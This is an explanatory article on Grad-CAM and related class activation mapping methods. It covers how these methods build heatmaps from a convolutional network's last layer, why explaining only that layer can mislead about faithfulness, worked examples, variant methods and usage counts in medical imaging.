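# Grad-CAM and last-layer attribution: why explaining only the final layers can mislead

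## Convolutional networks and heatmap explanations

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) is a method for explaining why an image classifier gave a photograph a particular label. It overlays a heatmap on the photograph, with the strongest colour where the method locates evidence for the label. Grad-CAM grew out of class activation mapping (CAM), which dates from 2016. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026) reviews 57 papers that propose, refine or test CAM-family maps. People use the maps mainly to check whether a classifier relies on the object or on something that tends to appear beside it.

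Grad-CAM builds its heatmap from activations deep inside the network rather than from pixels, usually using the last layer that still has a spatial layout. How well this heatmap represents the whole network depends on what the other layers do.

### From photograph to class scores

A convolutional network is a chain of layers, each of which turns one stack of number grids into another. Simonyan and Zisserman (2014) described a family of these networks in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*. The family is called VGG, after their research group at Oxford, and its design is regular enough to follow step by step. The example here is the version with sixteen layers of weights, given a photograph of a train on a railway track.

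The photograph enters as a grid of 224 by 224 pixels, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue. The first layer slides filters across it. A filter is a small set of weights, here 27, one for each colour of each pixel in a 3 by 3 square. At each position, the layer multiplies the weights by the numbers underneath, adds up the products and adds a constant. The results form a new grid of cells, called the filter's feature map or channel. VGG's first layer has 64 filters, so it produces 64 feature maps. Training on 1.3 million labelled photographs sets the filters' weights.

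The network then applies ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. A cell now holds zero if the filter's pattern is absent at that spot, and a larger number the better the match. Without a step like this, a stack of convolutions would amount to a single weighted sum, and extra layers would add nothing.

VGG shrinks the grids after every few convolutional layers by max-pooling, which keeps only the largest number in each 2 by 2 block of cells. Five poolings reduce the side of the grid from 224 to 112, 56, 28, 14 and then 7, while the number of channels grows from 64 to 512. Filters in the later layers work on all the feature maps of the layer before instead of on colours, so a 3 by 3 filter over 512 channels has 4,608 weights and can pick out a combination of earlier patterns.

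The last convolutional layer sits just before the fifth pooling layer. For the train photograph, it produces 512 feature maps of 14 by 14 cells. Each cell nominally covers a block of 16 by 16 pixels (224 / 14 = 16), although a much larger area of the photograph can influence it.

After this point, the spatial layout disappears. The network pools once more, puts the remaining 25,088 numbers into a single list and passes them through three fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input. The last layer produces 1,000 scores, one for each class in the training set. A final step converts the scores to probabilities, but explanation methods usually use the unconverted score.

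Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, examined what the layers of a similar, shallower network respond to by finding the images that most strongly activated a feature map and tracing the activity back to pixels. Early layers responded to edges, corners and patches of colour, middle layers to textures such as mesh, and late layers to dog faces, birds' legs and eventually whole objects in varied poses. But one late feature map, in the fifth layer, responded to the grass behind the foreground animals and objects. *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018), a review of the field, describes the same progression but warns that such descriptions rest largely on researchers' own judgement of the pictures.

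### Gradients

The gradient of a class score with respect to a number inside the network is the change in the score per small change in that number, with the other numbers in the same layer held fixed. If the gradient of the train score with respect to one cell is 0.5, raising that cell by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.005. A negative gradient means raising the cell lowers the score.

Backpropagation, the procedure also used to train the network, computes the gradient for every cell in every layer and for every pixel in a single backward pass. This is faster than nudging each cell in turn and rerunning the network. It starts at the score and works backwards, combining the effect of each layer with the effects already computed for the layers above it. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) turned the pixel gradients into a heatmap, called a saliency map, which is brightest where a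 small change to the pixel would change the class score most. Saliency maps tend to be noisy, and the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) presents Grad-CAM's use of an inner layer as a way to get a coarser map that carries more information about the class.

A gradient measures sensitivity, which is easy to confuse with contribution. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the difference with a model that predicts a person's capital from two investments:

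$$C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$$

The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar adds far more to the final capital in the second investment. But if the person put 1,000 dollars into the first and 10 into the second, the first accounts for 1,050 dollars of the final capital and the second for only 100. Both answers are correct, but they rank the investments in opposite orders. In a real network, the gradient also changes as the inputs change, so a cell may have raised the score a good deal as its value rose from zero and still have a gradient near zero at its present value.

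### Attribution

An attribution is the number a method assigns to a part of an input or layer for its contribution to an output. Ancona and colleagues define the task for a whole network as finding how much each input number contributes to one chosen class score. Arranging these contributions in the shape of the input photograph makes a heatmap, which commonly shows parts that raise the score in red and parts that lower it in blue.

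Attribution is narrower than explanation in the everyday sense. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, distinguish it from explanations by rule, example or counterfactual, and from causal claims. A causal claim is about what would happen if someone intervened to change a feature, and most attribution methods can support such a claim only under extra assumptions that their users seldom state.

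Three methods recur in the literature on heatmaps. Gradient times input multiplies each input number by its gradient, which gives the 1,050 and the 100 in the investment example. Integrated gradients, the subject of *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline, such as a black image, to the photograph, then multiplies that average by the difference between the two images. The resulting attributions add up to the change in the output between the baseline and the photograph. Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the class score and works backwards, layer by layer, dividing it among the units that fed into it until the whole score is distributed over the pixels. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues used this method to audit classifiers in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019).

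These methods are more closely related than they look. Ancona and colleagues proved that one common version of relevance propagation gives the same result as gradient times input when ReLU is the network's only non-linear function. In general, however, different methods give different maps for the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean that both ranked the features in the same order. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions. Integrated gradients, for instance, requires a baseline, and a black image is a natural choice for some photographs but an odd one for a photograph of a black cat.

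### The front end and the head

The most important choice for Grad-CAM is how far back to carry the explanation. A method can go all the way to the pixels, or stop at an inner layer and give attributions to the cells there.

It helps to write the network as two functions. Let $x$ be the photograph and $A$ the feature maps at the layer where the explanation stops. Then

$$A = g(x), \qquad S(x) = h(A) = h(g(x)),$$

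where $S$ stands for the class scores. The function $g$ is the front end: every layer from the image up to and including the chosen one. The function $h$ is the head: everything after it, ending in the class scores. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, make the same division and treat the front end as a preprocessing step. For a method that goes back to the pixels, there is no preprocessing and the head is the entire network. For Grad-CAM in its standard use, the front end contains all the convolutional layers.

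Stopping at the last convolutional layer therefore means explaining only the layers after it. The method attributes the train score to cells of $A$ and takes the numbers that the front end produced for this photograph as given. It does not explain how a rail, a wheel or a patch of gravel led to a large number in channel 212. Rao and colleagues point out that explaining only these later layers is considerably easier than explaining the full network.

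In the sixteen-layer VGG, an explanation of the head alone leaves out the front end, which has thirteen of the sixteen layers of weights. The three fully connected layers in the head hold about 124 million of the network's 138 million parameters, but the layer count is the better guide here because all of the conversion from pixels to patterns such as wheels happens in the front end. Many later networks also have a much smaller head that averages each feature map and applies a single linear layer, so explaining that head explains only one weighted sum.

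Grad-CAM combines the feature maps into one 14 by 14 grid, using weights derived from the gradients. Software then enlarges the grid to 224 by 224 with ordinary image resizing and lays it over the photograph. The resizing involves no calculation back through the front end, but the finished heatmap looks just like one calculated all the way back to the pixels.

### Faithfulness and localisation

Researchers judge heatmaps by two standards, faithfulness and localisation. Faithfulness is how well the heatmap matches what the network uses. Researchers typically test it by removing or restoring the highlighted parts of the image and measuring how the score changes. Localisation is how well the heatmap coincides with the object a person would point to, which they typically test by comparing the heatmap with a hand-drawn box or outline.

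A classifier can label the train photograph correctly by detecting the rails instead of the train. Trains nearly always appear on tracks, and the training labels give only the word "train" for the whole image, with no outline. Kolesnikov and Lampert (2016) argue in *Improving Weakly-Supervised Object Localization By Micro-Annotation* that such labels lack the information needed to separate an object from things that consistently appear with it. They grouped the internal patterns that a network associated with each of 1,000 classes and asked a person to mark which groups showed the object. For 182 classes, at least one group showed something else.

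Samek and Müller (2019), in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, describe a classifier that relied on this shortcut. It was a winning entry in PASCAL VOC, a long-running image recognition contest, and it recognised trains by the rails and boats by the water. Lapuschkin and colleagues make clear that it used Fisher vectors, an older technique, rather than a convolutional network. The case therefore proves that the shortcut is available in the data, but not that any given convolutional network uses it.

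Suppose a network recognises trains by the rails. A faithful heatmap then covers the rails and scores badly on localisation, while an unfaithful one that covers the locomotive scores well. To find out which heatmap is faithful, one has to change the image, for example by painting out the rails and checking whether the train score falls. A hand-drawn outline of the train cannot show this because, as Rao and colleagues note, scoring a heatmap against an object box assumes that the network uses only what is inside the box.

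*Railroad is not a Train* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2021) measured how much railroad CAM marks as train in photographs that contain both. For every 100 train pixels that the map correctly marked, it also marked about 11 pixels of railroad. The map's overall agreement with the true outline (the shared area divided by the combined area) was 52.9 per cent. The paper's method, which adds information about object boundaries during training, cut the 11 pixels to 2 and raised the agreement to 78.1 per cent. Its goal was accurate outlines for training a segmentation system, so every railroad pixel was a mistake. For someone who wants to know what the original classifier relied on, those pixels might be an error in the map or a correct record of a classifier that uses the rails, and the measurement is the same in either case.

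## How CAM and Grad-CAM turn the last convolutional layer into a heatmap

Grad-CAM generalises a simpler method called CAM. CAM works only for networks with the short kind of head mentioned earlier, which averages each feature map (global average pooling) and applies one linear layer. The linear layer multiplies each average by a weight for the class and adds up the results. These steps are simple enough that one can calculate exactly how much each cell in the last feature maps contributed to the class score.

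### Class activation mapping

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, derived CAM by rearranging the formula for the class score. (Later work usually cites the conference version, from 2016.) Let $A^k_{ij}$ be the cell in row $i$ and column $j$ of feature map $k$, let $Z$ be the number of cells in each map, and let $w^c_k$ be the weight that connects channel $k$ to class $c$. The score is then

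$$S^c = \sum_k w^c_k \, \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}.$$

In this order, the network averages each channel over all positions and then combines the channels. A sum comes out the same in any order, so one can also combine the channels at each position and then add up the positions:

$$S^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} M^c_{ij}, \qquad M^c_{ij} = \sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}.$$

The grid $M^c$ is the class activation map. Each cell holds the weighted sum of all channels at one position, and the average of the cells exactly equals the class score that the head computes.

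Zhou and colleagues wrote the pooling as a sum, without the $1/Z$. They also set the linear layer's bias to zero, which they found made little or no difference to accuracy. The bias is a constant added to a class's score whatever the photograph contains, so it has no position on the map.

Every class uses the same feature maps with different weights, so one photograph gives a different heatmap for each class. For a photograph of a domed building, the heatmap for "dome" covered the round upper part and the heatmap for "palace" covered the flat part below.

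CAM needs a single weight between each channel and each class, which most networks of the time didn't have. VGG, for example, has three fully connected layers in between. To use CAM on VGG, Zhou and colleagues replaced everything after the last convolutional layer with a new convolutional layer of 1,024 filters, global average pooling and a linear layer, then trained the network further. Its top guess was wrong on 33.4 per cent of photographs, up from 31.2. For AlexNet, an older and shallower network, the error rose from 42.6 to 51.1 per cent, and adding two more convolutional layers brought it down to 44.9. In each case, the map explains the rebuilt network, which differs somewhat from the original.

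The maps were good at finding objects, given that the networks were trained without boxes or outlines. Zhou and colleagues kept the part of each map above 20 per cent of its maximum and drew a box around the largest connected piece. They scored the boxes by the ImageNet contest's rule, which counts a guess only if the class is right and the box overlaps the object enough. With five guesses per photograph, their best network failed on 43.0 per cent of the validation set. The same network with max-pooling instead of averaging failed on 45.3 per cent. They argue that averaging did better because an average rises with every part of the object the network finds, whereas a maximum depends only on the most distinctive part.

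### Grad-CAM step by step

In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) removed the need to rebuild the network by replacing the class weights with gradients, which exist for any differentiable head, including VGG's three fully connected layers.

The procedure starts with an ordinary forward pass. For the train photograph in the sixteen-layer VGG, the ReLU after the last convolutional layer outputs 512 feature maps of 14 by 14 cells. The user picks a class, and backpropagation runs from that class's score $y^c$ to these feature maps and stops there. This gives one gradient per cell, or 100,352 in total.

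Grad-CAM then averages the gradients within each channel to get the channel's weight:

$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}.$$

This step reduces 196 gradients per channel to one number. Multiplying each feature map by its weight and adding up the results gives a single 14 by 14 grid, in which a ReLU sets the negative cells to zero:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k\right).$$

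The remaining steps are for display. The software resizes the map using bilinear interpolation, which fills each new pixel with a blend of the nearest cells. It also rescales the values so that the smallest becomes 0 and the largest 1, then converts them to colours.

Selvaraju and colleagues describe the weight $\alpha^c_k$ as a partial linearization of the network downstream of the feature maps. This means Grad-CAM treats the head as if it were a weighted sum, with weights suited to small changes around this photograph.

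Software labelled "Grad-CAM" does not always follow this method. In *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, Lerma and Lucas (2022) found implementations that start from the class probability instead of the raw score. The probability of "train" also rises when the score for "bus" falls, so the gradients mix evidence for trains with evidence against buses. Other implementations discard negative gradients before averaging but are still called Grad-CAM. Anyone comparing heatmaps from two papers would need to check the code.

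### Why the two methods agree

On a network with global average pooling and one linear layer, Grad-CAM gives the same picture as CAM. The score there is $\sum_k w^c_k \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}A^k_{ij}$, so raising any one cell of channel $k$ by a small amount raises the score by $w^c_k/Z$ times that amount. The gradient is therefore the same in every cell of the channel, and so is the average:

$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{w^c_k}{Z}.$$

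The weighted sum in Grad-CAM is thus the CAM map divided by $Z$. The main text of Selvaraju and colleagues' paper gives the two weights as equal, but its appendix includes the constant. This constant has no visible effect because rescaling the map for display cancels it. Grad-CAM also applies a ReLU, which Zhou and colleagues did not, so the two grids match in their positive cells, but Grad-CAM has zeros where CAM has negative numbers.

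The two methods also located objects about equally well. Grad-CAM on the unmodified VGG had a top-1 localisation error (one guess per photograph) of 56.5 per cent, against 57.2 for CAM on the rebuilt version. With five guesses, CAM had the slightly lower error, at 45.1 per cent against 46.4. A wrong class counts as a localisation failure, and the rebuilt network got the class wrong more often, so Grad-CAM's small lead on the first measure may partly reflect the unmodified VGG's better classification.

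Grad-CAM can explain a wider range of outputs than CAM, because the score $y^c$ can be any differentiable output, such as a word in a caption or the answer to a question about a picture. Selvaraju and colleagues asked a question-answering network for the colour of a fire hydrant with a red body and a yellow cap. The map for the answer "red" covered the lower part of the hydrant, and the map for "yellow" covered the cap.

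### A two-channel example

A network with two feature maps of 2 by 2 cells is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose channel 1 responds to wheels and finds one at the top left, and channel 2 responds to feathers and finds some at the bottom right:

$$A^1=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad A^2=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&4\end{pmatrix}.$$

The head has global average pooling and one linear layer. For the class "train", the weights are 2 for wheels and −1 for feathers. Each feature map averages 1, so the train score is $2\times1-1\times1=1$.

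Each map has four cells, so the gradient is $2/4=0.5$ in every cell of channel 1 and $-1/4=-0.25$ in every cell of channel 2. Averaging leaves these numbers as they are. The raw map is

$$0.5\,A^1-0.25\,A^2=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The map's cells add up to 1, the train score. The wheel added 2 and the feathers took away 1, so up to this point the map fully accounts for what the head did.

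The ReLU then changes the −1 to 0, and the feathers disappear from the map. If the feather value were 12 instead of 4, the train score would be $2-3=-1$. The raw map would have −3 at the bottom right, which the ReLU would also change to 0. The two photographs would produce identical heatmaps, although the head's output is evidence for a train in the first and against one in the second.

Rescaling removes the size of the score from the heatmap. It divides the remaining 2 by itself, so the top left cell becomes 1 and appears in the strongest colour. If every activation were a hundred times smaller, the train score would be 0.01 instead of 1, but the heatmap would be the same. A deep red patch marks the strongest positive evidence within its own photograph, but its colour doesn't show how strong that evidence is compared with the evidence in another photograph.

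Reversing the sign of the gradients in Grad-CAM can recover the lost evidence. Selvaraju and colleagues propose this to find regions that count against a class. In the example, the weights become −0.5 and 0.25, and only the feathers remain after the ReLU, with a value of 1. Rescaling then gives the feathers the same full colour that the wheel had in the ordinary map, even though they contributed half as much.

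### The test of the ReLU

Selvaraju and colleagues justify the ReLU on the grounds that negative cells probably belong to other objects in the photograph. To test it, they measured how well Grad-CAM finds objects with and without that step, on validation photographs from the 2015 ImageNet contest. They drew a box around the largest connected region above 15 per cent of the heatmap's maximum. The top-1 localisation error was 59.65 per cent with the ReLU and 74.98 per cent without it. (The 59.65 is higher than the 56.5 reported above because this test used a single crop of each photograph instead of ten.)

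The paper attributes this large difference to confusion between the objects in a photograph, but some of it may come from how the threshold interacts with rescaling. If software rescales the example's raw map without the ReLU, the −1 becomes 0, the 2 becomes 1, and the two empty cells become 0.33. The empty cells contain no evidence, but they exceed a 15 per cent threshold, so a box drawn around everything above the threshold would be too big.

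In the same tests, Selvaraju and colleagues tried changes that they did not adopt. Taking the absolute value of each gradient lowered the error to 58.19 per cent, slightly better than Grad-CAM. They note that the resulting maps looked a little worse, and that most ImageNet photographs contain only one class, so the test hardly penalises a map that also covers objects of other classes. Using the maximum gradient in each channel instead of the average made almost no difference, at 59.96 per cent.

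All of these figures measure localisation. Evidence against a class can affect the network's score for that class, yet including it in the map can make the bounding box less accurate. The test therefore supports using the ReLU to locate objects, but it doesn't show whether the ReLU makes the map a better account of how the network reached its score.

### Other ways to weight the channels

Most later methods keep the weighted sum of feature maps and change the weights. The table applies the main ones to the two-channel example.

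| Method | What sets a channel's weight | Weights in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Average gradient | 0.5 and −0.25 |
| Grad-CAM++ | Weighted sum of the positive gradients | 0.5 and 0 |
| XGrad-CAM | Average gradient, with active cells counting for more | 0.5 and −0.25 |
| Ablation-CAM | Relative fall in the score when the channel is set to zero | 2 and −1 |
| Score-CAM | Score of the photograph after masking it with the channel | Depends on the front end |
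| Eigen-CAM | Principal components of the feature maps | Not based on the class weights |

Grad-CAM++ was meant to do better than Grad-CAM on photographs with several instances of the same object. It discards negative gradients and multiplies each positive one by its own coefficient before adding them up. Lerma and Lucas found errors in the derivation of these coefficients. When they measured the coefficients on 10,000 photographs, nearly all were close to one half. Rescaling the heatmap cancels a coefficient that is the same everywhere, which leaves Grad-CAM with the negative gradients removed.

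They checked this by multiplying photographs by their heatmaps, so that only the highlighted parts stayed bright, and running the network again. On 4,219 photographs, the probability of the correct class was typically 1.24 times as high with Grad-CAM++ as with Grad-CAM. Dropping the negative gradients from Grad-CAM gave a ratio of 1.16, so this change alone gave most of the improvement. When they computed the gradients from probabilities instead of raw scores, the ratios were 1.27 for Grad-CAM++ and 1.25 for Grad-CAM without negative gradients.

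**XGrad-CAM** comes from *Axiom-based Grad-CAM* (2020), which starts from two properties that a map should have, sensitivity and conservation. Conservation is what the raw map had in the example, where the cells added up to the score. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, set out the formulas of several CAM methods in a common notation. Up to a constant, the XGrad-CAM weight is

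$$\alpha^c_k=\sum_{i,j}\frac{A^k_{ij}}{\sum_{a,b}A^k_{ab}}\,\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}.$$

XGrad-CAM's weight for a channel is an average of its gradients in which each cell counts in proportion to its activation. Multiplying this weight by the channel's total activation gives the sum of gradient times activation over its cells. XGrad-CAM therefore preserves this sum as the channel's total in the raw map, but spreads it over the cells in proportion to their activation. The code that Fu, Hu and colleagues published with the paper checks that, in networks with ReLU, these sums add up over all channels to the class score minus a bias term. In the example, the gradient is constant within each channel, so the weights are the same as Grad-CAM's.

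**Ablation-CAM** computes each feature map's weight without gradients. It sets the map to zero, recomputes the score, and divides the fall in the score by the original score. Without the wheel channel, the example's score drops from 1 to −1, giving a weight of 2. Without the feather channel, it rises from 1 to 2, giving a weight of −1. VGG needs 512 extra runs, but only of the head, because the change happens after the front end has finished. *FD-CAM* (2022), a related method, switches groups of channels on and off together and combines the result with gradient weights.

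**Score-CAM** (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) enlarges each feature map to the size of the photograph, rescales it to between 0 and 1, and multiplies the photograph by it, so that only the regions where the channel was active stay visible. It runs the whole network on the masked photograph and subtracts the score of a baseline image. A softmax, which converts a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, turns the results for all channels into weights. Positive weights on positive activations cannot give a negative cell, so no channel can count against the class, and the final ReLU has no effect.

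Wang and colleagues object to using gradients as weights because a channel can have a large gradient and still add little to the score. In one photograph, they compared three channels with Grad-CAM weights of 0.035, 0.027 and 0.021. Showing the network only the region picked out by the channel with the largest weight raised the score the least. They also tested 2,000 ImageNet photographs, keeping only the half of each photograph that the heatmap rated highest. The network's confidence in its class fell by 31.5 per cent on average with Score-CAM and by 47.8 per cent with Grad-CAM. The test somewhat favours Score-CAM, which also chooses its weights by masking the photograph and measuring the score.

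**Eigen-CAM** uses principal components, the directions in which a set of numbers varies most. Components calculated from the feature maps alone do not depend on the class score, so they would be the same for "train" as for "bus". A heatmap made from them can show where the last layer is active but cannot separate evidence for one class from evidence for another.

### The family in 2026

Grad-CAM is still the main reference method for this kind of explanation. The review by Eshghi and colleagues sorts its papers into eight groups, and gradient-free methods are among the largest. Gradient methods usually need one forward and one backward pass, while many gradient-free methods need more computation. The 2025 survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Biomedical Image Analysis* still treats CAM methods as one of the four main groups of visual explanation.

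Newer methods increasingly change parts of the calculation other than the weights. Finer-CAM changes the score to explain why one class scored higher than a similar one, which suits a classifier that has to tell two bird species apart. Others adapt the maps to vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and pass information between them through a mechanism called attention. A transformer has no convolutional feature maps, so these methods build the heatmap from the numbers attached to each patch or from the attention between patches.

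Eshghi and colleagues do not name a best method overall. Papers in the field measure faithfulness, localisation and robustness with different protocols, and the review compares results only where the protocols match or are clearly labelled.

Some users no longer average the gradients. *On Thin Ice* (2025) explains the output of an animal detector for aerial photographs using HiResCAM, which multiplies gradient and activation cell by cell, and LayerCAM, which can also use earlier layers. It uses these methods instead of Grad-CAM because the animals are often small, faint or partly hidden, and averaging over the whole grid loses spatial detail. Among the methods Taimeskhanov and colleagues describe, only HiResCAM does not apply a single weight to a whole feature map.

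## Why the last layer is the usual place to explain

Grad-CAM can run on any convolutional layer, because the class score has a gradient at each one. Selvaraju and colleagues chose the last one because they expected it to offer the best compromise between high-level meaning and spatial detail. Zeiler and Fergus had found that features in deeper layers are more specific to objects, but the fully connected layers that follow the convolutional ones discard the spatial grid. The last convolutional layer is therefore the deepest one where a feature such as a wheel still has a position.

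Selvaraju and colleagues checked this by running Grad-CAM at different depths. For the class "tiger cat", maps from AlexNet and VGG located the cat less and less well at layers closer to the image. They also tried residual networks (ResNets), in which shortcuts carry a block's input past its layers. In a 200-layer ResNet, maps from the final set of blocks located a cat and a dog correctly, but maps from earlier sets, where the grid is finer, did not. The maps changed little between most neighbouring layers and much more where the network shrinks the grid. They judged all of these maps by eye, on a handful of photographs.

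They attribute this to shallow layers having small receptive fields and responding only to local features. Grad-CAM's averaging probably adds to the problem, because it gives each channel a single weight. An early filter for vertical edges responds to the cat, the dog and the furniture, so the weight brightens all of those edges or none. LayerCAM weights each cell separately, and Eshghi and colleagues credit it with recovering fine detail from shallower layers, although they warn that gradients there can be noisy. A poor Grad-CAM map at an early layer is therefore weak evidence that the layer matters little to the decision.

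The compromise also loses some detail. When Selvaraju and colleagues used the maps as starting points for outlining objects, the maps missed some thin bicycles, possibly because a 14 by 14 grid is too coarse for them. In another photograph, the maps covered two people's faces but not their clothes. They suggest this is because faces are the most useful part for identifying a person. If so, the map correctly showed what the network relied on, even though it was a poor outline of the people.

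### Practical reasons

Grad-CAM takes little compute because it needs only one forward pass and a partial backward pass. Occlusion, a common alternative, involves covering part of the photograph, rerunning the network, recording how far the score falls, and repeating this elsewhere. Moving the cover across a 224-by-224-pixel photograph in steps of 16 pixels takes 196 runs. The difference matters more for microscope slides with billions of pixels. According to *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026), methods that sample random masks need thousands of forward passes per slide.

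Grad-CAM also works on a trained network without retraining. *Segmentation-Free 3D Deep Learning for CT-Based Chronic Rhinosinusitis Classification* gives this as the reason the method is widely used in medical imaging, and adds that it works with any convolutional network that has a differentiable head.

Another attraction is that each class gets its own map. Pixel-level methods of the time were bad at separating classes. Guided backpropagation, for example, changes the backward pass through each ReLU so that only positive gradients get through, and only to active cells. It draws crisp edges, but its maps for "cat" and "dog" in the same photograph are nearly identical. Grad-CAM's maps for the two classes each cover the right animal. When a captioning network produced a caption that included a man and a pizza, the Grad-CAM map covered both and left out a nearby woman who wasn't in the caption.

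A separate map for each class doesn't necessarily explain the network's choice between classes. Selvaraju and colleagues imperceptibly altered a photograph of a cat and a dog so that VGG gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999. The probability of "boxer", the dog's breed, fell from 0.40 to about $10^{-20}$. Grad-CAM's maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" still located the animals. Selvaraju and colleagues count this as robustness to adversarial noise, which is fair if the aim is to find the dog. But each map is computed from one raw class score, while the network's decision depends on how the scores compare, so a user could get a convincing map for "boxer" even when the network gives that class almost no probability.

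Grad-CAM's maps also look cleaner than pixel gradients, which tend to look like noise. The maps are smooth mostly because they have been resized, and resizing would make 196 random numbers look equally smooth.

### The original tests

Grad-CAM narrowly beat CAM in the ImageNet localisation test. Selvaraju and colleagues also ran two other methods on this test. One used pixel gradients, which a segmentation program turned into regions. The other, c-MWP (contrastive marginal winning probability), traces a class back through the network using probabilities instead of gradients.

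The table gives the top-1 errors. The last column is the share of photographs with a correct box divided by the share with a correct class, to separate finding the object from naming it.

| Method | Localisation error (%) | Classification error (%) | Correct boxes among correctly classified photographs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM on VGG | 56.51 | 30.38 | 62.5 |
| CAM on rebuilt VGG | 57.20 | 33.40 | 64.3 |
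| Pixel gradients on VGG | 61.12 | 30.38 | 55.8 |
| c-MWP on VGG | 70.92 | 30.38 | 41.8 |

CAM did slightly better on this measure, which suggests that Grad-CAM's small lead over CAM came from better classification. This comparison is rough because the two networks classified different photographs correctly. Grad-CAM's lead over pixel gradients is better supported because both methods explained the same network.

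The pointing test came from Zhang and colleagues, who had developed c-MWP. In their version, a method scores a hit if the brightest point of its map for a given class lies on an object of that class. This doesn't penalise a method for highlighting something when the class is absent, so Selvaraju and colleagues made maps for the network's five most likely classes and rejected a class if its map's maximum fell below a threshold. Correctly rejecting an absent class also counted as a hit. Grad-CAM scored 70.58 per cent in this version and c-MWP scored 60.30 per cent.

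Many photographs don't contain all five of the classes a network ranks highest, so correctly rejecting absent classes may account for a good part of both scores. Someone looking at an ordinary Grad-CAM heatmap can't reject a class this way, because rescaling hides how large the maximum was.

The paper also includes two studies with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Both used Guided Grad-CAM, which enlarges the Grad-CAM map and multiplies it, pixel by pixel, by the guided backpropagation map. The Grad-CAM map shows roughly where the class is, and guided backpropagation adds the edges and textures.

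In one study, 43 workers saw visualisations of photographs that each contained exactly two kinds of labelled object, and chose which of the two a visualisation showed. Each of the 90 combinations of photograph and class received nine ratings. Workers chose correctly in 61.23 per cent of cases with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44 per cent with guided backpropagation alone, compared with about 50 per cent expected from guessing. Guided backpropagation therefore did not help workers tell the classes apart, while Guided Grad-CAM had a real but modest effect, putting them about 11 points above chance.

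The other study tested whether explanations help people recognise the better of two networks. VGG was more accurate than AlexNet, with a mean average precision of 79.09 against 69.20, but the researchers used only photographs that both had classified correctly. They showed 54 workers a visualisation from each network and asked which network seemed more reliable, on a scale from −2 to 2, where positive numbers favoured VGG. The average was 1.00 with guided backpropagation alone and 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM, so most of the preference for VGG was present without Grad-CAM.

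Workers in these studies never rated a plain last-layer heatmap. The pictures they saw used guided backpropagation, which runs through the early layers to the pixels and adds detail that Grad-CAM alone leaves out. Workers may also have preferred VGG because its pictures looked more like the object, which is a sensible way to choose but weak evidence that the pictures matched what VGG used. The paper's evidence for faithfulness is a comparison with occlusion maps, in which Grad-CAM's rank correlation was 0.254.

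### How widely people use it

Paper Digest's *Most Influential ICCV 2017 Paper* (2026) ranks the Grad-CAM paper as the third most influential from the 2017 International Conference on Computer Vision. The number of people who use the method is harder to determine, but reviews of medical imaging give some counts.

*Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* (Al-Hammad, Khatatbeh and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 61 studies that used an explanation method. Grad-CAM accounted for 36 of the 76 recorded uses, followed by attention maps with 9. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for 3D Medical Imaging*, the CAM family appears in 21 of 32 studies. *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (2025) takes its counts from two earlier surveys of brain imaging, and the CAM family is the most common in both. *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* uses a broader category. Of the 305 studies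 that explained an already trained model, 163 used visual methods such as Grad-CAM, saliency maps or attention heatmaps.

These shares cover only studies that explained their models in some way, and many studies don't. *A scoping review of AI in the classification of oral cancer* included 127 studies, of which 47 used any explanation method and 31 used Grad-CAM. In *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis*, only 40 of 213 studies included an explanation, with Grad-CAM among the most common choices. Researchers in these fields tend to use Grad-CAM when they want a heatmap.

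Researchers also apply Grad-CAM to vision transformers, where the case for the last layer is much weaker. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) screened about 550 papers and found 175 that used Grad-CAM or a close relative on a transformer. Of these, 101 cited only methods designed for convolutional networks, and 26 justified their adaptation or named an earlier one that they followed. Most of the 175 papers (135) used the maps only as illustrations, 23 built them into a larger method, and 17 used them for measurement.

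A standard vision transformer computes its class scores from a single class token, which belongs to no particular patch of the image. By the final layer, the patch tokens may no longer affect the score, so their gradients vanish and a map weighted by them can be nearly blank. Wall and colleagues found that intermediate layers often gave more plausible maps. They counted well over 100 reasonable ways to make a Grad-CAM-style map for one common transformer, depending on the layer, the numbers taken from it and the weighting. If a paper reports only "we used Grad-CAM", readers can't tell whether the author picked the map that looked best.

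### From the heatmap to the network

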